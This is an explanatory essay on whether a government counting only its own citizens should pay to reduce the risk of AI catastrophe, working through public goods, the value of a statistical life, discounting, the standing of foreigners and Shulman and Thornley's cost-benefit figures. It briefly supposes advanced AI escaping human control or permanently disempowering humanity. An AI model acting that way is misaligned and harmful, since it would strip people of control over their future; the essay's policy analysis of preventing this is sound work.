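# The national-interest case for government spending on AI risk

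## The question and the economics behind it

The national-interest case for government spending on AI risk is that a state should pay to make an AI catastrophe less likely even if it counts only its own people. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by advanced AI that kills a large part of humanity or permanently disempowers it, whether because people lose control of the systems or because someone misuses them. Most arguments for preventing such an event appeal to the interests of humanity as a whole or of future generations. The national-interest case takes a national-only standpoint, which gives weight to a state's own people and none to foreigners, and it doesn't rely on the interests of future generations. It uses the cost-benefit methods that finance ministries already apply to roads and flood defences.

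The finance ministry of an invented country of 50 million people receives a request for $10 billion for AI safety. The money would fund research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and a public body to test the most capable ones. Officials may count only the benefits to their own citizens. The spending would cost $200 per person and slightly reduce each citizen's chance of dying in a catastrophe.

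It isn't obvious what the officials should do. The loss at stake is about as large as a loss can be, so even a small cut in its probability may be worth a great deal. But the country has only 50 million of the world's eight billion people, so 159 of every 160 lives the programme protects are foreign, and the ministry has to value them at zero. Richer states face the same danger and might pay to reduce it. The ministry could refuse on the grounds that its $10 billion may add little if they do pay, or that it may be too small to help if they don't.

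### Public goods and free-riding

Safety from an AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. A public good that benefits every country is a global public good. The problem of funding public goods also arises at a much smaller scale.

Ten households share a lane that floods. A wall across the bottom of the lane would cost $1,000 and save each household $300 in damage, or $3,000 in all, so it is worth building. But no household will build it alone, because it would pay $1,000 to save $300. If they split the bill at $100 each, every household would be $200 better off. A household that refuses to pay does better still if the other nine go ahead, because they pay about $111 each and it saves the full $300 for nothing. Benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it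 is called free-riding. Households can reason this way without malice, and if enough of them do, the wall isn't built and the lane floods.

If the house at the lowest point of the lane stands to lose $1,500 instead of $300, its owner will pay the whole $1,000 for the wall and come out $500 ahead. The nine neighbours get the wall for free, even if the owner doesn't care about them. So whether a public good gets funded despite free-riding depends on whether somebody's private stake is bigger than the cost. The national-interest case is that some states are in the same position as the owner of the low house.

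The owner of the lowest house will still build too small a wall. Suppose an extra foot of height costs $400, saves that owner a further $200 and saves each of the nine neighbours $50. The extra foot is worth $650 to the lane, but the owner won't build it because their own share is only $200. If two houses stand at the low point, each owner would build alone if necessary but would much prefer that the other did, so a wall they both want may go up late. Two large states that both fear an AI catastrophe could wait for each other in the same way.

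Economists inside government have begun to discuss AI in these terms. In a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, a minister in the treasury portfolio, argued that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on reducing extinction risk, because doing so is a global public good and because it benefits people not yet born, who can neither pay nor vote. Leigh's first case study was advanced AI.

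### Putting a price on risk and on time

To compare $10 billion with a lower chance of death, the ministry needs both in the same units. Economists usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. For example, suppose a town's water supply gives each of its 10,000 residents a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $500 for a filter that removes the danger. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent, on average, one death, so that is the value of a statistical life in the town. It does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent their own certain death or a neighbour's. Economists estimate these values from surveys and from people's choices, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

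At the town's rate, the deaths of all 50 million citizens of the invented country would count as a loss of $250 trillion. The programme's $10 billion cost is 1/25,000 of that, or 0.004%. So if the programme lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.004 percentage points (a fall from 5% to 4% is one percentage point), its benefit to the country alone exceeds its cost.

It is fair to find $250 trillion an odd sum, since it is roughly twice what the whole world produces in a year and no country could pay it. But no one is asking the ministry to pay it, because the sum enters the appraisal only after it is multiplied by a small change in probability. The ministry is being asked to pay $200 per citizen for a 1-in-25,000 cut in the risk of death, exactly the rate at which the townspeople bought their filter. The weaker part of the case is the assumption that $10 billion would cut the risk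 by that much. That depends on how far the probability of catastrophe falls for a given sum spent, and the value of a statistical life has no bearing on it.

Time also matters, because the ministry pays now to reduce a future danger. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an appraisal reduces the value of future costs and benefits. At 3% a year, $100 due in ten years counts as about $74 today, and $100 due in fifty years as about $23. The usual reasons for discounting are that money can earn a return in the meantime and that people will probably be richer later, so an extra dollar will mean less to them. At this rate, a programme that prevents a catastrophe in the next ten years keeps most of its value, while one that prevents the same catastrophe in 2100 loses almost nine tenths.

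### Where the argument came from

Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, applied these methods to the worst disasters in *Catastrophe* (2004). He included AI among the dangers, but it was not central to the book. *The Big One*, a long review by Parson (2007), describes Posner as examining asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. According to the review, Posner argued that all of them deserved more thought and effort than they were getting, and that a simple cost-benefit framework could handle them consistently.

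Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. A hostile reviewer in Mises Daily, an outlet for free-market economists, thought the figure showed that the method was absurd. If anything, it was low by the standards of a rich country, since it works out at less than $100,000 for each person alive in 2004. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), written after the Indian Ocean tsunami, he judged that measures such as sirens and better emergency services would probably have cost less than the average losses that tsunamis cause. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would not be worth the cost, because the yearly cost of protection has to be compared with the yearly expected loss, not with the full damage of one great wave.

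The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point about public goods slightly earlier, in a 2002 article. He wrote that reductions in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, are global public goods, so the market may supply too few of them. He drew the cosmopolitan conclusion that respect for national sovereignty was no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. In the better-known *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argued that because humanity's entire future is at stake, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value on many theories of value. That argument is of little use to a ministry that counts only the benefits to its own citizens.

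Carl Shulman, a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered an argument that a government ministry could use. His argument in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, starts from the fact that US government agencies will already spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life. At that price, the death of every American would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes over the coming century at about one in six. Removing a hundredth of that risk, or about 0.17 percentage points, would then be worth up to $2.2 trillion to the United States in American lives alone. Shulman thought this reduction would cost far less if the money were well spent, and estimated that the benefits would probably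 exceed the costs by more than 1,000 to 1.

Shulman's total is more than twice Posner's, even though it leaves out about 95% of humanity, because he used a much higher monetary value per life. For a rich country, the loss is still large when foreigners are excluded.

If the case is that strong, one would expect governments to have acted on it already. Shulman gave a political explanation for why they had not. Spending on flood defences rises after a flood and falls as voters forget it, and voters have no memory of disasters that have never happened. Asteroids are a partial exception, since reasoning of this kind helped NASA win funds for tracking them. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a million centuries. If such an impact would kill all Americans, multiplying its annual probability by $1,300 trillion makes preventing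 it worth about $13 million a year to them, enough for some telescopes and not much else. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley later developed the sketch into a full calculation for the United States. The arithmetic justifies large budgets only where the probability of disaster is far higher than it is for asteroids, as many experts believe it is for AI.

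### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Current estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from well under 1% to near certainty, partly because people are answering different questions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The largest survey to ask AI researchers about extinction had 2,778 respondents in 2023. AI Impacts, which ran it, reports in its *FAQ* that the median chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.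 *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean for one wording was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. The same paper found a median between 40% and 60% among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Prominent individuals also disagree widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, thinks the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. American national security practitioners gave no single number, but in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026), 61% placed the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set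 for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

The reliability of these estimates is disputed. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages have no data behind them and lend false authority to a guess. Hinton largely agrees, and has called all such estimates, presumably including his own, "just making a wild guess". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking researchers about extinction inflates the answers. AI Impacts responds to a related concern, that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part. It found that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence against that selection bias, but weaker evidence that the question didn't steer respondents, since every version of it mentioned extinction. When the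 UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, the existential threat did not dominate the replies. That result is compatible with the 5% median, since someone can give catastrophe a 5% chance and worry more about something else.

It is sensible to treat the probability of catastrophe as an input that each reader or ministry can set, and to see how far the conclusion depends on it. For the invented country, the conclusion depends on it a good deal. If a catastrophe would kill every citizen, the $10 billion breaks even, before any discounting, once it reduces the risk by 0.004 percentage points. That is one part in 2,500 of the risk if the risk starts at 10%, but one part in 20 if it starts at 0.08%, which would be a large reduction for one mid-sized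 country's programme to achieve. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of the population, near the minimum that the forecasters had in mind, the required shares would rise to one part in 250 and one half. The ministry would be paying for a reduction in risk, but none of the surveys cited here included a question about how much of the risk a given sum would remove.

To appraise the spending, the analyst first decides whose losses count, puts a money value on reducing the risk to those people and discounts that value to the present. The analyst then considers the size of the budget, which the economist Charles Jones has modelled, and the effect of other states' spending. The last step is to add the benefits that stay within the country, from protection it can keep for its own people to military and economic by-products, and subtract the expected cost of letting a rival state pull ahead in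 AI.

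## Deciding whose losses count

Before pricing anything, the analyst must decide whose gains and losses to count, a question economists call standing. A county that builds a bridge must decide whether to count the benefits to drivers from the next county. A national government must decide whether to count foreigners abroad. It also has less obvious cases to settle, including foreign nationals who live in the country, its own nationals who live abroad, and people not yet born who will be alive when a disaster strikes.

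Whether the invented country counts citizens or residents makes little difference to the case for its $10 billion AI programme. Suppose that 4 million of its 50 million people are foreign nationals, and that another 2 million of its own nationals live abroad. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the narrowest rule, which counts only citizens living in the country, would count 46 million deaths. A broad rule that counts all residents and citizens abroad would count 52 million. The weight given to foreign lives matters far more. In the table, each life is worth $5 million before weighting, as in the example of the town with the unsafe water, and the break-even cut in risk is calculated as before.

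| Who counts | Value of the lives at stake | Cut in risk at which $10 billion breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens living at home | $230 trillion | 0.0043 percentage points |
| All residents | $250 trillion | 0.0040 percentage points |
| All residents, and nationals abroad | $260 trillion | 0.0038 percentage points |
| All residents, and everyone else at 1% weight | $648 trillion | 0.0015 percentage points |
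| All residents, and everyone else at 10% weight | $4,225 trillion | 0.00024 percentage points |
| Everyone in the world equally | $40,000 trillion | 0.000025 percentage points |

If a government valued a foreigner's life at only a hundredth of a resident's, its estimate of the programme's benefit would still more than double, because there are 159 foreigners for every resident.

### What governments tell their analysts

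*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, requires every appraisal to cover all UK residents and leave out visitors and "potential residents". Analysts may sometimes add people living overseas, such as service personnel on foreign postings. The main exception is foreign aid, where the appraisal includes costs and benefits to the recipient country. The benefits to Kenyans of AI safety work would therefore count if ministers funded it in Kenya as an aid project, but not if they funded the same work in London from the science budget.

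Under the British rule, if a council's scheme significantly affects people elsewhere in the United Kingdom, its analysts should estimate and include those effects. For example, they would count the houses that a flood wall protects in the next county. The rule still excludes the protection an AI programme gives people in France.

In the United States, the rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and regulation. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) covered spending programmes, and the AI safety request would be one. It directed analysts to focus on benefits and costs to American citizens and to report effects outside the country separately. OMB replaced that circular in 2023. Most of the argument about standing has been over the wording of Circular A-4, which covers regulations. The 2003 version told agencies to focus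 on benefits and costs to citizens and residents, and also to report foreign effects separately.

The Biden administration loosened this rule in OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023). Agencies were still usually expected to focus on citizens and residents, including citizens living abroad. But an agency could include effects on foreigners in its main analysis if they were a useful stand-in for effects on Americans, or on national interests, that were hard to measure directly. It could also do so if counting foreigners might persuade other countries to do the same, or if legal obligations supported a global calculation. An agency that took the global view generally had to publish a domestic figure as well, unless it couldn't separate the two with reasonable accuracy. It also had to treat foreign benefits and costs consistently. For example, an agency that counted foreign lives saved by an AI safety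 rule would also have to count the rule's cost to foreign AI companies.

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the revision was to cover proposed rules from March 2024 and the remaining final rules from January 2025. In January 2025, President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), an executive order requiring OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. Even a government that cares about foreigners therefore has a practical reason to work out the national-only figure, because a programme whose domestic benefits alone exceed its costs is still justified when a new administration changes whose benefits count.

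None of these documents settles how to treat future children. British appraisals of new roads cover 60 years, so they already include journeys by people not yet born. An analyst can likewise count children who would die in a catastrophe in 2045. The generations that would never exist if everyone died are harder to count because the benefit to them is existence itself, which the usual methods give no monetary value. In a footnote to the 2023 circular, OMB allowed agencies to consider long-run effects on future generations when a regulation might prevent a catastrophe. The national-interest case leaves out the generations that extinction would prevent, so its estimates are lower than those of any method that gives their existence positive value.

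### The precedent of carbon

Governments have already fought over whose losses count for one global public good, the reduction of greenhouse gas emissions. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used estimates of the cost of greenhouse gases since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Most of the harm from a ton emitted in Ohio falls on people outside the United States, so the estimate depends heavily on whether it includes their losses.

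Lisa Friedman of the New York Times reports that the federal government's estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $42 under President Obama, less than $5 in Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. The first Trump administration had switched from counting global impacts to counting domestic ones, according to the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank. A regulation that cost $30 for each ton it avoided would have passed a cost-benefit test under Obama, failed under Trump and passed easily under Biden, though its effect on the climate would have been the same.

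Standing doesn't explain all of these swings. Trump's officials also used a higher discount rate for some of their estimates, and Biden's used a lower one along with newer models. The domestic figure also wasn't a reliable measure of harm to Americans. In 2021 OMB and the other agencies working on the estimate concluded that the available models could produce only an unreasonably incomplete underestimate of that harm, which was part of why they recommended the global figure.

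In May 2025 the second Trump administration abandoned the common figure. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, Clark (2025) told agencies to limit their analysis of greenhouse gas emissions. Argus Media reported that the White House expected "few to none" of the agencies' decisions to need a dollar value for emissions. Where the law requires one, agencies are to count only domestic effects unless the law requires a broader count.

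### Selfish reasons to count foreigners

A government with no concern for foreigners may still lose a great deal when they suffer. If a disaster ruins a trading partner, exporters lose customers and factories lose parts. The disaster may also start a war that draws the country in, or send refugees across its borders. A domestic-only rule already includes all of these losses, because they fall on the country's own people. In 2023, OMB told agencies not to exclude benefits to Americans merely because they flow through foreign channels. But the losses are hard to estimate. An analyst who can't estimate them may enter zero, which is certainly too low, or use the global figure, which may be far too high. The British rule also leaves a gap for the refugees, who are only potential residents before the disaster.

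The other selfish reason is reciprocity, the hope that if one country acts on the global figure, others will too. Imagine ten identical countries. A ton of carbon does $10 of damage in each, or $100 in all, and costs $60 to avoid. A country that avoids a ton on its own pays $60 to save itself $10. If all ten avoid a ton, each pays $60 and saves $100. So the country that moves first breaks even if five of the other nine follow, and gains if more do.

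Reciprocity counts only if the other countries act because the first one did. If they would have cut their emissions anyway, the first country still spends $60 for only $10 of benefit. The first country gains the full global figure of $100 only if all nine others follow. It gains $60 if five follow and $10 if none do. Reciprocity is a good reason to add something to the domestic figure, but using the whole global figure requires the most hopeful assumption about other governments.

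Economists who reviewed the draft 2023 circular for OMB objected along these lines. Glenn Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, accepted that using a global value could bring a gain by making international agreements more likely, but noted that the gain would depend on uncertain negotiation and compliance. Blomquist wanted the main analysis to cover citizens and residents within the country's borders.

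In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, argued that agencies should always report the benefits to the United States, including those to citizens and military personnel abroad, and should treat that figure as the main one. American statutes often give their purpose as benefiting "the Nation". Without a domestic figure, nobody can tell how a policy affects fairness among Americans. A single global total also doesn't show how the agency valued foreign deaths. In its 2022 work on carbon, the Environmental Protection Agency used the American value of a statistical life for deaths in the United States and adjusted the value for income elsewhere. Readers who disagreed with that choice couldn't recalculate the total without separate domestic and foreign figures.

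Viscusi wanted to keep the global figure, which governments need in order to set efficient climate targets together. He also treated reciprocity as a domestic benefit, along with any value that Americans place on foreigners' welfare. Listing direct domestic benefits, an estimate for reciprocity and the global total separately seems the best way to handle the dispute, because a finance minister can then reject one of them without rejecting the rest.

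### When everyone is at risk

Separating domestic from foreign harm is much easier for human extinction than for carbon emissions. If everyone dies, the domestic loss includes the death of every resident, which an analyst can count using a census, without modeling how crop failures in one region affect prices in another.

A domestic-only rule would cut the value of preventing extinction by about 96% if every life has the same value, because Americans are about 4% of the world's people. That is a larger cut than the drop from $42 to $5 in the social cost of carbon. The cut is smaller if the analyst values lives by income, as the Environmental Protection Agency did for foreigners, because Americans earn about a quarter of the world's income. But the remaining benefit can still justify a large budget. On Shulman's figure of $1,300 trillion for the deaths of all Americans, reducing the chance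 of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $13 billion to the United States.

For a smaller country, the choice of rule can decide whether the spending is worthwhile, as it did for the $30 regulation. Suppose the invented country's $10 billion also cuts the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. The benefit is $400 billion if the ministry counts everyone in the world equally, but $2.5 billion if it counts only residents, in which case it should refuse. The same cut at the same price would be worth buying for the United States even if it counted only its own citizens. A small country that counts only its residents can still have a case for spending, but it should ask for stronger evidence, because the programme has to cut the risk by 160 times as much to justify its cost as it would under the global rule.

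The case is weaker for disasters that stop short of extinction. An AI-enabled attack might kill a tenth of humanity, all of it abroad. A domestic-only appraisal would then count no deaths, so the only benefit of prevention would be avoiding indirect losses. Suppose the invented country has a national income of $2 trillion and loses 10% of it each year for five years because its trade collapses, a total of $1 trillion. To break even against this loss alone, the $10 billion programme would have to cut the chance of the attack by a full percentage point, 250 times the reduction it needs when every resident's life is at stake. If the attack also led to a war that killed 1% of the country's people, the loss would rise to $3.5 trillion and the required reduction would fall to about 0.3 points. On these assumptions, indirect losses can add to the national-interest case, but they justify far less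 spending than a direct threat to the country's own people.

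## Pricing a cut in risk to the nation's own citizens

A government that counts only its own people needs to know what they gain when the chance of a catastrophe falls. Shulman and Thornley worked this out for the United States. They asked whether a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test based on American lives alone.

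### The American calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. To estimate its likelihood, they rely mainly on Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe before then would kill at least 5/9 of people. If everyone is equally exposed, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, which they put at roughly ten times the risk from car accidents.

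Shulman and Thornley expect the package to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, at a cost of less than $400 billion. Each American's risk of death would then fall by 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, which they round down to 0.055. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 deaths avoided.

The figure of 181,500 lives saved is an average over very unequal outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the package makes no difference to whether a global catastrophe happens, and in the remaining case it saves more than 180 million Americans. Cost-benefit analysis values this gamble the same as saving 181,500 people for certain.

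Shulman and Thornley price each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation was using in 2021. This makes the benefit $1.27 trillion if the whole reduction in risk comes this year. To be conservative, they then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and gets the whole benefit at the end. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate they cite from American regulators, cuts the benefit to $646 billion, which is still $1.60 for every dollar spent. The package costs about $1,200 per person, and the benefit is worth nearly $2,000 per person.

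Some of that benefit goes to children born during the decade. Shulman and Thornley estimate that if the package prevented a catastrophe in 2035, Americans already alive in 2025 would get about 80% of the years of life it saved. Those Americans' share of the $646 billion is about $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government ignores everyone born later.

These figures are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk, which by itself raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. If they also use the Department of Transportation's main value of a life for 2021, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by five, and the higher value of life and lower discount rate together multiply it by about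 two and a half.

They also tried a measure from medicine, where analysts often ask what a treatment costs for each extra year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, the cautious version of the package is worth about $412 billion, so it only just passes. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers have cited since the 1990s, the benefit would be half that and the package as a whole would fail. Shulman and Thornley object that the $50,000 has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation or rising incomes. They believe many of the individual measures would pass even at $50,000. Still, the package's margin in the cautious case is thin.

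### How much of this is about AI

Very little of the money in the package is for AI. The $400 billion figure is rounded up generously from $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biological threats. The biological share includes ten years of the pandemic funding that the Biden administration requested in its 2023 budget, and a national system for detecting new pathogens in waterways and sewage. The nuclear measures cost up to $10 billion. AI safety research and AI governance work cost up to another $10 billion, about 3% of the $319.6 billion.

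The 0.1-point cut in risk is for the whole package, and Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of it they expect from the AI work. The $646 billion is therefore not an estimate of the value of spending on AI safety alone.

The pandemic measures have an independent justification. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Pandemics on that scale have come about once a century, so there is at least a historical record to reason from, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

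The same test can be applied to the AI money alone. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion breaks even at a cut of about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% for AI over a century is about 1% a decade if the risk is constant. The programme would then have to remove roughly 1/700 of the risk to break even. If the risk this decade is only 0.1%, it would have to remove about 1/65.

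One part in 700 looks like a low bar for $1 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020 that is probably out of date. A field that small may well have good projects that lack funding. This is a reason for optimism about the first few billion dollars, but it doesn't show how much risk they would remove.

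### The weakest number

Shulman and Thornley say that a full defence of the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk would need more space than they had, so they offer a thought experiment instead. They imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are unsure about. They think it plausible that their package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand of these worlds.

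This makes the claim easier to grasp, but it doesn't add evidence. A better check is to compare the cut with the starting risk of 1.85%. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about one part in 18 of that risk, and the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, or one part in 30. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points would require one country's programme to remove more than a quarter of the danger to the whole world within ten years. That seems ambitious, particularly for AI, where much of the danger might come from developers in other countries.

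Treating the measures as one package can also hide waste. Suppose half of the $400 billion produced three quarters of the benefit. The better half would yield benefits of about $485 billion for $200 billion, and the worse half only about $160 billion for the same price. The package's total benefit would exceed its cost, but the government should buy only the better half. This is less of a worry if the true benefit is 20 times the cost, because then even the poorer measures may be worth buying.

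One measure can also reduce the benefit of another. Shulman and Thornley give an invented example in which there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection halves the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk. But once the government has paid for early detection, safer laboratories remove only another quarter of a point, because there is less risk left to remove. Research on controlling AI and a public body that tests AI models could overlap in the same way. An official who estimated the effect of each separately and added the two would overstate the total reduction in risk.

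### Whether a price for small risks fits a catastrophe

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada's Cost-Benefit Analysis Guide for Regulatory Proposals* sets the Canadian value at C$6.5 million in 2007 dollars, or C$6.50 for a one-in-a-million cut in one person's risk of death. Few people would find that price strange, but at the same rate a cut of ten percentage points would be worth C$650,000 to each Canadian, which is more than most of them have.

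The guide makes a similar point about ordinary goods. A market price is a fair measure of the value of small changes in the quantity of a good, but it can be misleading when a regulation removes a product altogether. For large cuts in the risk of death, the formula gives values far above what people can pay.

Like the calculation for the invented country, Shulman and Thornley's avoids this problem because the change in each person's risk is small. Their package lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 a year, and the studies behind the official values often deal with changes of around 1 in 10,000. The formula would give the wrong answer if a government used it to decide what to pay to remove a 10% risk. The government would instead need a model in which people become poorer as they buy more safety.

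The Canadian guide distinguishes what people would pay for a good outcome from the compensation they would want for accepting a bad one, and notes that the two can be very different when the change is extreme or when people feel entitled to what they have. Someone who would pay C$5,000 to avoid a danger might refuse C$50,000 to let an AI company impose it. Official values don't reflect this difference, so they may be too low for citizens who think they have a right not to be put at risk.

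It is harder to say whether preventing a death in a catastrophe is worth the same as preventing a death on the road. Workers who ask for extra pay to do dangerous jobs are thinking about dying while everyone else lives on. Part of their concern is leaving their children without a parent, which wouldn't apply if the children died too. But most parents would pay much more to stop a danger that threatened the whole family. Neither wages nor the usual surveys show the net effect of these considerations.

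Shulman and Thornley suggest that the value of a statistical life (VSL) should be higher here, because dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic would be worse than dying in a crash. They point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, now advises against such adjustments. Its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* found that cancer did affect people's answers, but that cancers and their circumstances varied too much for a standard premium to be practical. If the evidence can't support a premium for cancer, which economists have asked many people about, it can't support one for AI catastrophe, so an appraisal should leave that premium out of its main figure.

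Adding what citizens would pay to save each other creates a similar problem. Shulman and Thornley note that people who care about their neighbours also care about their neighbours' tax bills. My pleasure that my neighbour is safer and my regret that my neighbour is paying for it cancel out, so if an analyst counts only the pleasure, the government will buy more safety than either of us wants.

The formula's largest omission is the harm to people who don't die. A catastrophe that killed 5/9 of Americans would leave nearly 150 million survivors in a ruined country, and the calculation leaves out what they would lose. It also leaves out the harm of an AI takeover that left most people alive but permanently without power over their own future, though the spending is partly meant to prevent that outcome. Shulman and Thornley count all of Ord's 10% for AI as a risk of mass death, which overstates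 the deaths if some of that risk is of disempowerment. A careful analyst would estimate the two risks separately and state that there is no accepted price for disempowerment.

### The same sum for other countries

With those limits in mind, the calculation works for any country:

**National benefit = cut in risk × chance of death if the catastrophe happens × population × value of a statistical life**

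The cut in risk has to go in as a fraction, so 0.1 percentage points is 0.001. The result is the benefit before discounting.

The value of a statistical life is the hardest of the national figures to find, though it is easiest to find for the United States. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, twice the figure in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case. Canada tells its departments to raise its figure of C$6.5 million in line with consumer prices, which makes it about C$9.6 million in 2025, or US$6.9 million at C$1.40 to the US dollar.

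Britain's transport department has a value for preventing a death, though the country's main appraisal manual did not list one in its 2022 edition, according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*. A minister told Parliament in 2002 that the department's value was £1.14 million in 2000 prices (Hansard). The road research company TRL says in *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* that the method behind the figure has not changed since 1997. Raising the £1.14 million in line with national income per person gives roughly £2.6 million today, or $3.4 million. A real British appraisal should use the current figure from the department's *TAG data book*.

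Singapore doesn't seem to have a general official value. In a parliamentary exchange in the Leader of the Opposition's *Studies on Annual Mortality and Cost Associated with Air Pollution* (2022), an MP asked whether the government would develop its own yardstick for deaths from air pollution. The minister, Amy Khor, replied that even academics debate and misunderstand the value of a statistical life. The OECD's estimate for the United States, $8.5 million in 2022 dollars, is a reasonable stand-in because the two countries have similar national income per person. It may be too high, since Hoon and Lim surveyed 801 Singaporeans and permanent residents aged 40 and over and got values between S$850,000 and S$2.05 million in 2007 money. Even the top of that range would cut the Singaporean benefit in the table by more than two thirds.

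The table uses rounded recent populations, a world population of 8.2 billion and a 5/9 chance of death. The last column shows the undiscounted benefit of cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point.

| Country | Population | Value of a statistical life | Share of world population | Share of world total, lives priced in line with national income | Benefit of a 0.001-point cut |
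|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | $14.2 million | 4.1% | 26% | $26.8 billion |
| United Kingdom | 70 million | $3.4 million | 0.9% | 3.4% | $1.3 billion |
| Canada | 41 million | $6.9 million | 0.5% | 2% | $1.6 billion |
| Singapore | 6.1 million | $8.5 million | 0.07% | 0.5% | $0.3 billion |

Canada gains more than Britain in this table, despite having far fewer people, because its official value is higher. Canadians are not in more danger or twice as rich. The OECD finds that official values are higher in the United States and Canada than in Europe even after adjusting for income. If Britain adopted the OECD's own estimate for the European Union, $8.4 million, the British benefit would rise from $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion.

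New Zealand's transport agency raised its value of a statistical life from NZ$5 million in 2022 to NZ$12.5 million in 2023, after a review of studies from other countries. This made the estimated benefit of each life saved by its safety projects two and a half times as large, although the danger had not changed. A team of Canadian economists has argued for a value about 60% above the official one. A finance ministry can reasonably ask to see the result at both the official value and a more recent estimate, particularly if its own figure is decades old.

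The value of preventing a death should also rise over time. The OECD recommends increasing it in line with real income per person. Shulman and Thornley kept theirs fixed for the decade. Ten years of income growth at 2% a year would have added about a fifth to their estimated benefit.

### What a country's share does and doesn't decide

The two share columns differ because one is based only on the number of people, while the other also values their lives according to national income. The OECD recommends assuming that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, which makes a country's share of the total value equal to its share of world income.

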